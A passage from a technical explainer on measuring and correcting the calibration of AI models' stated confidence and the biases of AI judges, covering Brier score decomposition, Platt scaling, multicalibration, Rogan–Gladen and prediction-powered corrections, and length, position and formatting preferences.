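If that isn't enough, the hospital can refit the model, giving new weights to predictors such as age, laboratory results and previous admissions. Refitting can change which patients rank as high-risk, whereas adjusting the intercept or applying a positive slope leaves the ranking unchanged. But refitting requires the model's inputs as well as its scores, and it produces a new model instead of a corrected output. It also needs more data. A traditional rule of thumb is ten events per coefficient, so a model with 20 predictors would need 200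 readmissions, or 2,000 patients at a readmission rate of 10%.

### What recalibration leaves unchanged

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right (or the event happened) and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. Meteorologists split it into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)²
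- resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)²
- uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

Here ō is the base rate, the overall share of right answers. Reliability measures miscalibration, so zero is best. Resolution measures how far the success rates at different confidence levels lie from the base rate, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. The split is exact when every case in a bin has the same stated probability.

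The table applies it to the invented assistant, which is right 62.5% of the time overall. The last column gives the AUROC, a measure of ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half.

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated: 90% or 50% | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.234 | 0.230 | 0.63 |
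| Log-odds halved: 75% or 50% | 0 | 0.016 | 0.234 | 0.219 | 0.63 |
| Always 62.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.50 |

Halving the log-odds removes the whole reliability term. It leaves resolution and AUROC unchanged because the same answers stay in the same two groups, in the same order. Any correction that strictly preserves order also leaves both unchanged. Isotonic regression can merge groups into ties, but it cannot move a lower-ranked answer above a higher-ranked one.

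The system in the bottom row always gives the base rate as its confidence. This makes it perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Its Brier score is worse than that of the overconfident original, whose confidence separated the safer answers from the riskier ones.

### How well calibrated current models are

Deployers will usually have to measure calibration themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

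Independent tests find that models are overconfident on average, but results differ widely between tasks. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on hard logic problems and, with one exception, underconfident on easier science and reading questions. To vary difficulty alone, the researchers asked models to guess a person's age at death and state the probability that the guess was within a given number of years, then compared the answers with true probabilities from US life tables. On the hardest version, average confidence was 34% when the true probability was under 10%. Across all versions, models built for step-by-step reasoning had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of about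 4 points, compared with 15 for ordinary chat models.

A single temperature cannot correct both kinds of error. A temperature fitted on the science questions would make the model more confident, which would worsen its calibration on the logic problems.

Models also differ widely on the same questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. Some were about details that only someone who had been there could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 they would have scored by picking one of the four options at random and stating 25% confidence. Some of the gap between models reflects how many questions they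 got right, because the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, so a deployer who lowered its confidence on the assumption that language models are overconfident would make its calibration worse.

Calibration is much worse on unfamiliar material. On questions about local cultures, *MSQA* (2026) reports an ECE of 34 points for GPT-5.2, 39 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68 for Qwen3-Next. For most models, only 20 to 50% of answers given with more than 90% confidence were right. On Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, models had calibration errors of 34 to 89 points as of August 2025, by a related measure that gives large gaps more weight. That benchmark makes models look more overconfident than they are on questions chosen without regard to their answers, because contributors could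 submit a question only if several leading models had failed it.

A more recent case shows that a large error in a model's stated confidence may have little to do with how it ranks problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the statement was flawed. For the other 87, the model's average stated probability was 62%, but it settled nine, or 10%.

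The Brier score was 0.351. The counts reported for each confidence band imply a reliability term of about 0.267, a resolution of 0.010 and an uncertainty of 0.093. Nearly all of the avoidable error was therefore miscalibration, and stating 10% for every conjecture would have scored 0.093. Choosing 10% requires hindsight, but the result shows how much an intercept alone could reduce the error. The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use these probabilities to decide which conjectures to try first, but not to predict how many attempts will succeed.

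Nine successes are too few to fit much more than an intercept. Even that intercept might not apply to conjectures that a mathematician picks, because a list of problems that the model rated as promising will contain many that it overrated.

### Correcting AI forecasts of events

AI systems that forecast events can have the opposite fault. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models hedge, giving probabilities too close to 50%. It describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which ten agents search the news and forecast independently, and a supervising agent investigates their disagreements. To correct the hedging, the system ends with Platt scaling, using an intercept of 0 and a slope of √3 (about 1.73), which turns 60% into 67% and 85% into 95%.

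They took the slope from earlier theoretical work instead of fitting it, to avoid tailoring it to their test. They also tried fitted corrections, on the same benchmark (leaving out each question in turn) and on a different one. These are the Brier scores on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a standard set of forecasting questions:

| Correction | Fixed in advance | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on a different benchmark |
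|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 | – | – |
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Isotonic regression lost most of its benefit and Platt scaling lost about half when the calibration questions came from a different source. A slope chosen without any of this data did almost as well as the best fitted one.

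The correction may account for only part of the improvement shown in the table. The uncorrected score of 0.1140 matches that of a plain average of the ten forecasts, while 0.1076 is the score of the complete system. The supervising agent had already reached 0.1125 without Platt scaling, so the correction may have contributed only about 0.005. That still moved the system from just behind a group of expert human forecasters, who scored 0.1110, to just ahead of them, although the final difference was not statistically significant. The humans' forecasts also improved when scaled with a slope of about 1.7, so hedging is not unique to AI.

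Changing a probability from p to q improves the expected Brier score only if the true frequency is closer to q than to p. Raising 60% to 67% therefore improves the expected score if such events happen more than about 63.5% of the time. If the system is less underconfident than that, the change makes its expected score worse.

This may be what happened in a later study that Alur co-wrote. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied the same slope to forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search, and the Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The difference could be chance, but the correction brought no visible benefit. It also made the forecasts less consistent with one another. For example, if a system gives 70% to an event and 40% to its opposite, the two add up to 110%. After the correction they become 81% and 33%, which add up to 114%.

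Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, likewise found that the benefit depends on the model. Murphy tried Platt scaling with and without separate adjustments for each source of questions. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, accuracy improved by 0.7 to 1.8 points on a 100-point scale derived from the Brier score, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro there was no clear gain. The gains with Kimi were smaller when the system could see a crowd forecast, which left less to correct.

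Yuan and colleagues got better results by using more than the forecaster's stated probability. They trained a small language model to read the forecaster's reasoning on a question and on several related ones, then revise the probabilities. This lowered the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1375. When they withheld the reasoning, the improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. Averaging ten runs of the original forecaster gave 0.1417, which was not significantly worse than the trained model's score, but it left many more contradictions between forecasts.

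### Calibration within overlapping groups

A correction can also use visible features of each case. Suppose an AI judge assigns an 80% probability that a person would prefer the first answer in each of 200 pairs. People prefer it in 160 of them, so the judge looks calibrated. But they prefer it in only 65 of the 100 pairs where it is longer, and in 95 of the other 100. Replacing 80% with 65% or 95%, depending on length, reduces the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.1375. The gain comes entirely from better resolution, which adjusting the 80% alone could not have improved.

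Length is only one such feature. The judge may also favour whichever answer comes first, or answers from its own family of models, and a single pair can belong to several of these groups. A separate correction for every combination would soon run out of data, while correcting one group at a time can upset another. Multicalibration is a requirement that the probabilities be calibrated in all the groups at once, at every level of confidence. In symbols, for each group g and confidence band I,

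|E[(Y − f) × g × 1(f in I)]| ≤ α × τ

Y is the outcome, f is the corrected probability, and g is 1 for cases in the group and 0 for others. The term 1(f in I) is 1 when f falls in the band and 0 otherwise. The tolerance is α, and τ scales it to the random variation expected in the group. A typical algorithm searches for a group and band where the average error is too large, adjusts the probabilities there, and repeats until it finds none. Each substantial adjustment lowers the squared error, so the algorithm eventually stops.

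*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (October 2026) applies this to AI judges in a method called CaLLM. The judge was Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta. Human preferences from five datasets served as the right answers, with 709 to about 74,000 comparisons per dataset. For each pair of texts, the method takes the judge's stated confidence and a numerical summary of how the texts differ. An existing multicalibration program then looks for groups of pairs with systematic errors, without a list of known biases. The method doesn't use the judge's parameters, so it would also work for a deployer who sees only the judge's text.

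The researchers measured the worst calibration error among groups defined by position, length and model family. CaLLM reduced this error by a median of 64%, 60% and 46% respectively, compared with 36%, 22% and 31% for the best competing method. The comparison is uneven because some competing methods use no human labels, but in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias, CaLLM also beat ordinary recalibration methods that had labels. Agreement with human preferences rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. Telling the program which pairs belonged to the known groups reduced the errors further, by about a third on average for length.

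The gains were largest on the large datasets. On the smallest, with 709 comparisons, errors of 12 to 13% remained for position and model family. According to the paper, the method may also not protect groups that are missing from the calibration data, or groups whose errors cannot be detected from the numerical summary of the texts. If the calibration set contains no pairs in Swahili, for example, it provides CaLLM with no evidence about how the judge errs on Swahili answers. The guarantee is also weaker for rare groups, because the formula averages over all cases and a large error in a small group can stay within the tolerance.

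### Learning from the records of several models

A deployer can also train a separate model to estimate whether an answer is right. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can predict its own mistakes better than another model can. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which questions each model would get right. When the predictor saw only the question, Llama was no better than Qwen at predicting Llama's results. When the predictor also saw Llama's answer, Qwen did better than Llama, probably because Qwen knew more of the right answers.

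If self-knowledge gives no advantage, one predictor can work for many models. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on eight models' graded answers to MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Given a question and an answer, the trained model estimates the probability that the answer is right. On Llama3-70B's answers, its estimates had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.58 for Llama's own confidence. Recalibrating Llama's confidence could not have produced this gain, because AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked, and recalibration cannot reorder them.

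The predictor worked well on models whose records were not in its training data. On answers from Phi-3-mini, which belongs to a different family from the eight models, its ECE was 1.7 points, against 2.6 for a predictor trained on Phi's own record, and it ranked the answers slightly better. For Qwen3-32B, a larger model than the predictor, the two approaches performed about equally well.

When Xiao and colleagues moved the predictor from MMLU to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.90 for both. But it was less well calibrated: its ECE was 10.5 points, compared with 2.3 for the predictor trained on TriviaQA. The researchers then recalibrated its probabilities on 5% of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 graded answers, and its ECE fell to 3.1.

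## Correcting rates and averages when an AI does the labelling

Many users need a rate rather than a label for each item. A company may want to know what share of its chatbot's answers are correct, and a political scientist what share of speeches discuss the economy. An AI judge (a language model that grades or labels text) can label 10,000 items cheaply, while the budget for human labels may cover only 200. Averaging the AI labels does not remove the judge's bias, but if the human labels are correct, the user can use them to estimate the bias and correct for it.

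### Working back from the judge's error rates

Suppose every answer is either right or wrong. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the probability that it passes a right answer. Its specificity, q₀, is the probability that it fails a wrong one. If a share θ of the answers are right, the judge passes a share

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

The first term is the right answers that it passes, and the second is the wrong answers that it passes by mistake. Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀), so

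θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) gave this kind of correction for medical screening, where the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who are ill.

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 60% of a chatbot's answers, the corrected rate of right answers is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3/0.6, or 50%. This matches the observed 60%, because if 50 of 100 answers were right, the judge would pass 45 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones, or 60 in total.

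This judge would pass 30% of the answers if none were right and 90% if all were. Its raw score is therefore too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above. It also understates differences, so a chatbot that improves from 50% to 70% correct appears to improve only from 60% to 72%. Subtracting a fixed 10 points from every raw score would be right only when the true rate is 50%.

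### How precise the corrected rate is

The user has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the human labels, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes it. The approximate variance of the corrected rate is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

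Here n is the number of items with only an AI label, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of answers that humans labelled right and wrong. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, with slight adjustments for small samples.

In the example, suppose the judge has labelled 10,000 answers and people have labelled 200, half of them right. The standard error is 4.6 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 41% to 59%. The AI labels account for only 3% of the variance, so having the judge label another 90,000 answers would barely narrow the interval.

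The correction divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, so it magnifies errors in the raw score more when the judge is weak. This divisor is the gap between how often the judge passes right answers (90%) and how often it passes wrong ones (30%). The gap here is 0.6, so an error in the raw score is multiplied by 1.7. With a gap of 0.1, it would be multiplied by 10. If the gap is zero, the judge passes right and wrong answers equally often, and its score contains no information about the true rate.

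The correction can be very imprecise when the thing being counted is rare. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had correctly returned positive results for 208 of 221 infected people and negative results for 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study. If one more of them had tested positive, the corrected prevalence would have been −1%. Someone using an AI judge to count rare safety failures has the same problem, and needs people to check many harmless outputs to estimate how often the judge wrongly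 flags them. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten answers of each kind, then collecting more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty.

For the judge in the example, they estimate that about 200 human labels give an interval less than 10 points wide when the raw score is 30%. That is an easy case because this judge produces a raw score of 30% when no answer is right. The corrected rate is therefore zero, and the lower half of the interval is cut off, since a rate can't be negative. At a raw score of 60%, an interval that narrow requires about 640 human labels by their variance formula, even with unlimited AI labels.

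A user who ignored the judge and averaged human labels would need only about 380 of them. By their calculations, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity has to reach about 85% on both before this correction beats human labels alone. At 90%, the correction is better only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. Lee and colleagues checked seven recent judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. None was good enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

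With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes as the calibration set, the correction brought the average error in six models' win rates close to zero. The intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

### When the new cases differ from the labelled ones

The main advantage of this correction is that the human labels don't have to come from the batch being evaluated. Suppose the chatbot now faces harder questions and only 20% of its answers are right. The judge passes 42% of them, and the formula corrects this to 20%. A user who knew only that the judge was 10 points too high would subtract 10 points and report 32%.

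The correction works if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both batches. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that evaluators use the same judge and prompt for both. But an unchanged judge can make more errors on different material. If the new wrong answers are more fluent, its specificity might fall from 70% to 60%. It would then pass 50% of the batch, and the formula would estimate that 33% of the answers are correct when the true figure is still 20%. The drop in specificity would add 8 points to the raw score, and the formula would divide those by 0.6, making the corrected estimate about 13 points too high.

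The user cannot detect this from the judge's labels. A pass rate of 50% is consistent with the old error rates if 33% of answers are right, and with the new ones if 20% are right. Only a pass rate below 30% or above 90% would be impossible under the old error rates, a warning sign that Edwards and colleagues also describe. Otherwise the user needs many new human labels. A random sample of 100 new answers would include about 80 wrong ones, so the estimated specificity would have a standard error of about 5 points, and a fall of 10 points would be barely detectable.

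Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an answer's style or length may affect the judge differently across datasets. They suggest estimating separate error rates for, say, short and long answers, but this only deals with differences the user has thought of.

A judge's error rates can also change with the model it grades. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) give an extreme case in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. Suppose a judge grades several models on yes-or-no questions by comparing their answers with its own, and every model correctly answers all the questions the judge does. The models then differ only on questions the judge gets wrong, where it marks their right answers as wrong, so it ranks them in exactly the reverse order. By contrast, in a simulation on MMLU, the set of exam questions mentioned earlier, a judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its errors at random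 kept the ranking almost intact. A user comparing models therefore needs some human labels for each of them.

### Adding the average gap

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the human labels more directly. They take the AI's average over the large set and add the average difference between the human and AI labels on the items that have both:

estimate = average AI label + average of (human label − AI label)

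In the example, people pass 100 of the 200 answers and the judge passes 120 of them, so the average gap is −10 percentage points. The judge passes 60% of the other 10,000, so the corrected estimate is 50%.

The two averages come from separate items, so their variances add:

standard error = √(variance of the gap/200 + variance of the AI labels/10,000)

The gap is −1 for the 30 wrong answers that the judge passed, +1 for the ten right answers that it failed, and 0 for the rest. The variance is 0.19 for the gap and 0.24 for the AI labels. The standard error of the corrected rate is √(0.00095 + 0.000024), or 3.1 points. The 200 human labels alone would give a standard error of 3.5 points.

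The same human labels gave a standard error of 4.6 points under the Rogan–Gladen correction because that method uses them only to estimate how often the judge errs. It doesn't use the fact that half of the 200 answers were right, which is good evidence about the true rate if people labelled a random sample. Prediction-powered inference uses that evidence, but it requires the average gap to be the same in both sets. The gap changes with the true rate, and for this judge it is −10 points when half the answers are right and −22 when a fifth are.

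A user who takes a fresh random sample from each batch avoids this problem. Even if the judge's error rates change, the new gap includes the change. The method makes no assumption about what kind of errors the AI makes, and it works for average scores, medians and regression coefficients as well as yes-or-no labels. However, *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the AI's labels must not depend on the human ones. If a user tries ten prompts, picks the one that agrees best with the 200 human labels, and then measures the gap on the same 200, the measured gap will probably be too small.

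The basic version can also be worse than ignoring the AI. If only 10% of answers were right, the gap would have a variance of 0.21, compared with 0.09 for the human labels themselves. A later version fixes this by giving the AI labels a weight λ:

estimate = λ × (average AI label) + average of (human label − λ × AI label)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it is the average of the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that with a suitable λ its variance is no higher than that of the human-label average. The best λ is close to the slope from regressing human labels on AI labels, which is 0.61 in the example. MOS similarly uses a smaller coefficient for an imperfect cloud forecast, 4 instead of 8.

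The table compares the methods on the invented judge. The last two columns show the results when the user reuses the old human labels on a new batch in which 20% of answers are right.

| Method | Standard error, original batch (points) | Original batch (truth 50%) | New batch, same error rates (truth 20%) | New batch, specificity down to 60% (truth 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels alone | 0.5 | 60% | 42% | 50% |
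| 200 human labels alone | 3.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 4.6 | 50% | 20% | 33% |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 3.1 | 50% | 32% | 40% |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.61 | 2.8 | 50% | 39% | 44% |

The correction that is most precise on the original batch is the least accurate on the new one because it relies most on the old human labels. Users should prefer prediction-powered inference if they can label a random sample from every batch, but Rogan–Gladen is better if they have only one old calibration set and expect the true rate to change.

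*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas and software for planning how many human labels to collect, and warns that treating AI labels as human ones leads to samples that are too small. With unlimited AI labels, the tuned method needs about 240 human labels to produce an interval 10 points wide in the original batch.

### Restricting the judge's error rates

If the user knew the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly, the standard error of the Rogan–Gladen estimate would fall from 4.6 points to 0.8. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to capture some of that gain in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* by restricting the error rates to a plausible range. Their method considers only error rates in that range and picks the combination of true rate, sensitivity and specificity that makes the observed human and AI labels most probable.

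In principle, a user could take the range from past experience with the judge. Shen and colleagues computed it from the human labels in their experiments, so the method still needed those labels. They chose ranges with a 75% probability of containing the true value. For a judge that passed 90 of 100 right answers, the range for sensitivity would be roughly 86% to 93%.

In tests on a classifier of toxic comments and on a model's unsafe replies, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% relative to existing corrections, including tuned prediction-powered inference. That is about as much as adding 10% more human labels would reduce it. Splitting the items by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce.

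In exchange, the method introduces some bias. If a user imposes the wrong error rates, the resulting bias remains however many labels the user adds. When failures are rare, a wrong false-alarm rate causes most of the bias, as in the HIV survey. The paper's theory covers fixed error rates but not ranges estimated from labels that the method then reuses, so the support for using those ranges comes from the experiments.

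### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many human labels an AI judge can replace. With random samples and yes-or-no labels, even unlimited AI labels can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between human and AI labels. No unbiased method can do better than tuned prediction-powered inference. For the invented judge, ρ² is 0.375, so 200 human labels combined with AI labels can give at most the precision of 320 human labels alone.

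They then show that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge is right at least half the time and is no more accurate than the model it grades. In that case, correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed for the same precision.

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and the judge is also right about 90 of the 100 answers. In the best case for the user, the judge catches all ten wrong answers, and its only mistakes are failing ten right ones. The 80 answers it passes are then all right, so the user has nothing left to find out about them. But half of the 20 answers it fails are also right, so its verdict on those is no more informative than a coin toss.

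Before the judge's verdict, the variance of a label is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Afterwards it is 0.25 for the 20% of answers the judge marked wrong and zero for the rest, which averages 0.05. Each human label is therefore worth 0.09/0.05 = 1.8 labels used without the judge. If the model and the judge are both 99% accurate, the figure is 1.98. The judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, so people still have to separate the judge's mistakes from the model mistakes the user wants to count. High agreement between the judge and humans doesn't help, because a good model makes few mistakes to count.

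A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model raises the limit to four, and one that makes a tenth as many raises it to 20. The limit therefore matters most to someone testing a new model that may be better than any available judge. It matters less to a deployer who uses a strong model to check a cheap one, or whose task is much easier to check than to do.

In practice the savings in human labels were often smaller. Dorner and colleagues calculated them for models from 2023 and 2024 on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. Adding the AI judge's yes-or-no verdicts made each human label worth less than two labels used alone, except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little. Each label was then worth slightly more than two when Llama 3.1 405B graded Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate. Dorner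 and colleagues report that earlier studies of prediction-powered evaluation rarely found gains above 50%.

### False conclusions from AI-labelled data

Researchers often label data to test a hypothesis, for instance that one party's speeches discuss the economy more often than another's. Biased labels can do more harm here than when estimating a single rate. Suppose 20% of each party's speeches discuss the economy, and the AI detects 90% of those. It also wrongly flags 30% of one party's other speeches and 35% of the other's. The AI's labels then give rates of 42% and 46%. With 10,000 speeches per party, this false difference is nearly six standard errors. A researcher who trusts the labels will call it highly significant, and having the AI label more speeches will make it look even more significant.

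Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often AI labels lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and several prompts, which produced 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses on these labels and compared each conclusion with the one from human labels. The conclusions were wrong for about 31% of the hypotheses with the best models and 50% with the smallest. Missed effects were more common than false ones. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real effect, the estimated size was within 10% of the true size only 2.7% of the time.

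The name "LLM hacking" alludes to p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives a significant result. By picking among the models and prompts tested, a dishonest researcher could have produced a significant effect for 94% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed, and reversed the direction of 68% of the real effects. Accurate labels did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions. In one task, some labels scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure and still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

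Some of the errors reflect the test's strict cutoff. Baumann and colleagues counted an effect as real if its p-value on the human labels was below 0.05, and as absent otherwise. Error rates approached 70% near that threshold, where a second set of human labels might also have changed the result. But error rates were also high for clear-cut effects, and Baumann and colleagues report that their estimates changed little when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results. The newest models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may do better.

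They also tested design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference, two corrections related to prediction-powered inference. Without correction, false positives occurred in 30 to 38% of cases where there was no effect, against the intended 5%. Confidence-driven inference reduced this to about 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it substantially. But false negatives rose by up to 60 percentage points compared with simply mixing human and AI labels.

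Baumann and colleagues regard this as an unavoidable trade-off. An uncorrected analysis detects many real effects partly because it treats thousands of biased labels as precise, which also makes it report effects that don't exist. A corrected analysis has to account for the uncertainty in estimating the bias from only 100 human labels. With 50 human labels per party and rates near one half, the estimated difference between parties has a standard error of 10 points. A judge as good as the invented one would reduce that to about 8, so the researcher would still usually miss a real difference of 10 points.

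On average, human labels alone did better than the corrections. With 1,000 human labels and no AI labels, about 20% of conclusions were wrong, fewer than with any method that used AI labels. This is surprising because, in theory, a well-tuned correction should be at least as precise as the human labels it uses. One possible explanation is that the user has to use the same limited human labels to estimate how much weight to give the AI labels, and errors in that estimate can reduce precision more than a mediocre AI judge improves it. When people could label only a very small sample, adding labels from a strong model did reduce the overall risk of a wrong conclusion.

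## Correcting an AI judge's preference for length, format and position

Many users ask an AI judge which of two answers is better, for example to rank chatbots or to pick the best of several drafts. The verdict depends partly on features that should not count, such as an answer's length, its formatting, and whether the judge sees it first. A user with human verdicts on a sample of pairs could correct for these features with a method such as CaLLM. Most users have only the judge's own verdicts, and the usual correction is to try to estimate the bias from those.

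### How strong the preferences are

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then showed the two similar answers to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 picked the same answer both times in 65% of cases. Claude-v1 did so in only 24%, mostly because it favoured whichever answer came first. To test for length bias, they took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

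Those results no longer describe the leading models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) ran the same tests on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Swapping the answers' positions changed 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for the two older judges, but at most 6 for the newer ones, after subtracting the number that changed from sending the same prompt again.

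GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, but all five judges from 2026 penalised them, and padding the better answer changed more than 5% of their verdicts. A deployer who marks down long answers because of the 2023 findings could therefore make a current judge's errors worse.

Cheaper judges may still have the old faults. Typed decision models return a probability for each option without writing text, and the judges from 2026 typically cost 37 times as much as these models. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models. All eight had a position bias, of up to 24 verdicts in 100, although the prompt told them to ignore the order of the options.

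*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges from 2024 and 2025 and found that formatting had a larger effect than position. The judges compared pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, which adds headings, bold text and lists. The share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time. Lukassen and colleagues did not test formatting, so it is less clear whether the newest judges share this preference.

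The measured size of a bias also depends on the test. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured how far the share of wins for the first answer differed from one half. Among 21 judges, the figure ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B. It was 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Soumik found position scores of at most 0.04 for all five judges tested, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. Soumik used pairs of identical answers and let the judge declare a tie, which probably made the test easier.

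Under one set of instructions, Norman and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (below 0.011 for every judge). But this measure does not hold content fixed, so a judge that rewards extra information and penalises padding could have a correlation near zero and still make errors because of length.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tried to hold quality fixed by rewriting the answers. They removed a feature from the better answer, added it to the worse one, and counted how many of the judge's correct verdicts became wrong. When the feature was length, 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts and 31% of o4-mini's became wrong. When it was formatting, the figures were 22% and 14%. Counting only verdicts that were correct at first helps separate bias from an inability to judge, though some of these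 verdicts might have changed even if the judge had seen the same answers again.

### Adding length to the model of the verdicts

The usual correction starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a quality θ and predicts the verdict from the difference:

log-odds(judge prefers A to B) = θ_A − θ_B

If A's quality score is 1 higher than B's, the judge should prefer A about 73% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the quality scores that best explain the observed verdicts, much as a chess rating system infers players' ratings from game results.

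To allow for bias, the user adds two terms. When A comes first,

log-odds(judge prefers A to B) = θ_A − θ_B + c(x_A − x_B) + κ

Here x is a feature such as length, c measures how strongly the judge rewards it, and κ is the advantage of coming first. After fitting the equation, the user drops the last two terms and ranks the competitors by θ. Each formatting feature needs its own additional term. Chatbot Arena corrects its human votes this way for answer length and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. Controlling for these features changed the ranking of models, according to LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024).

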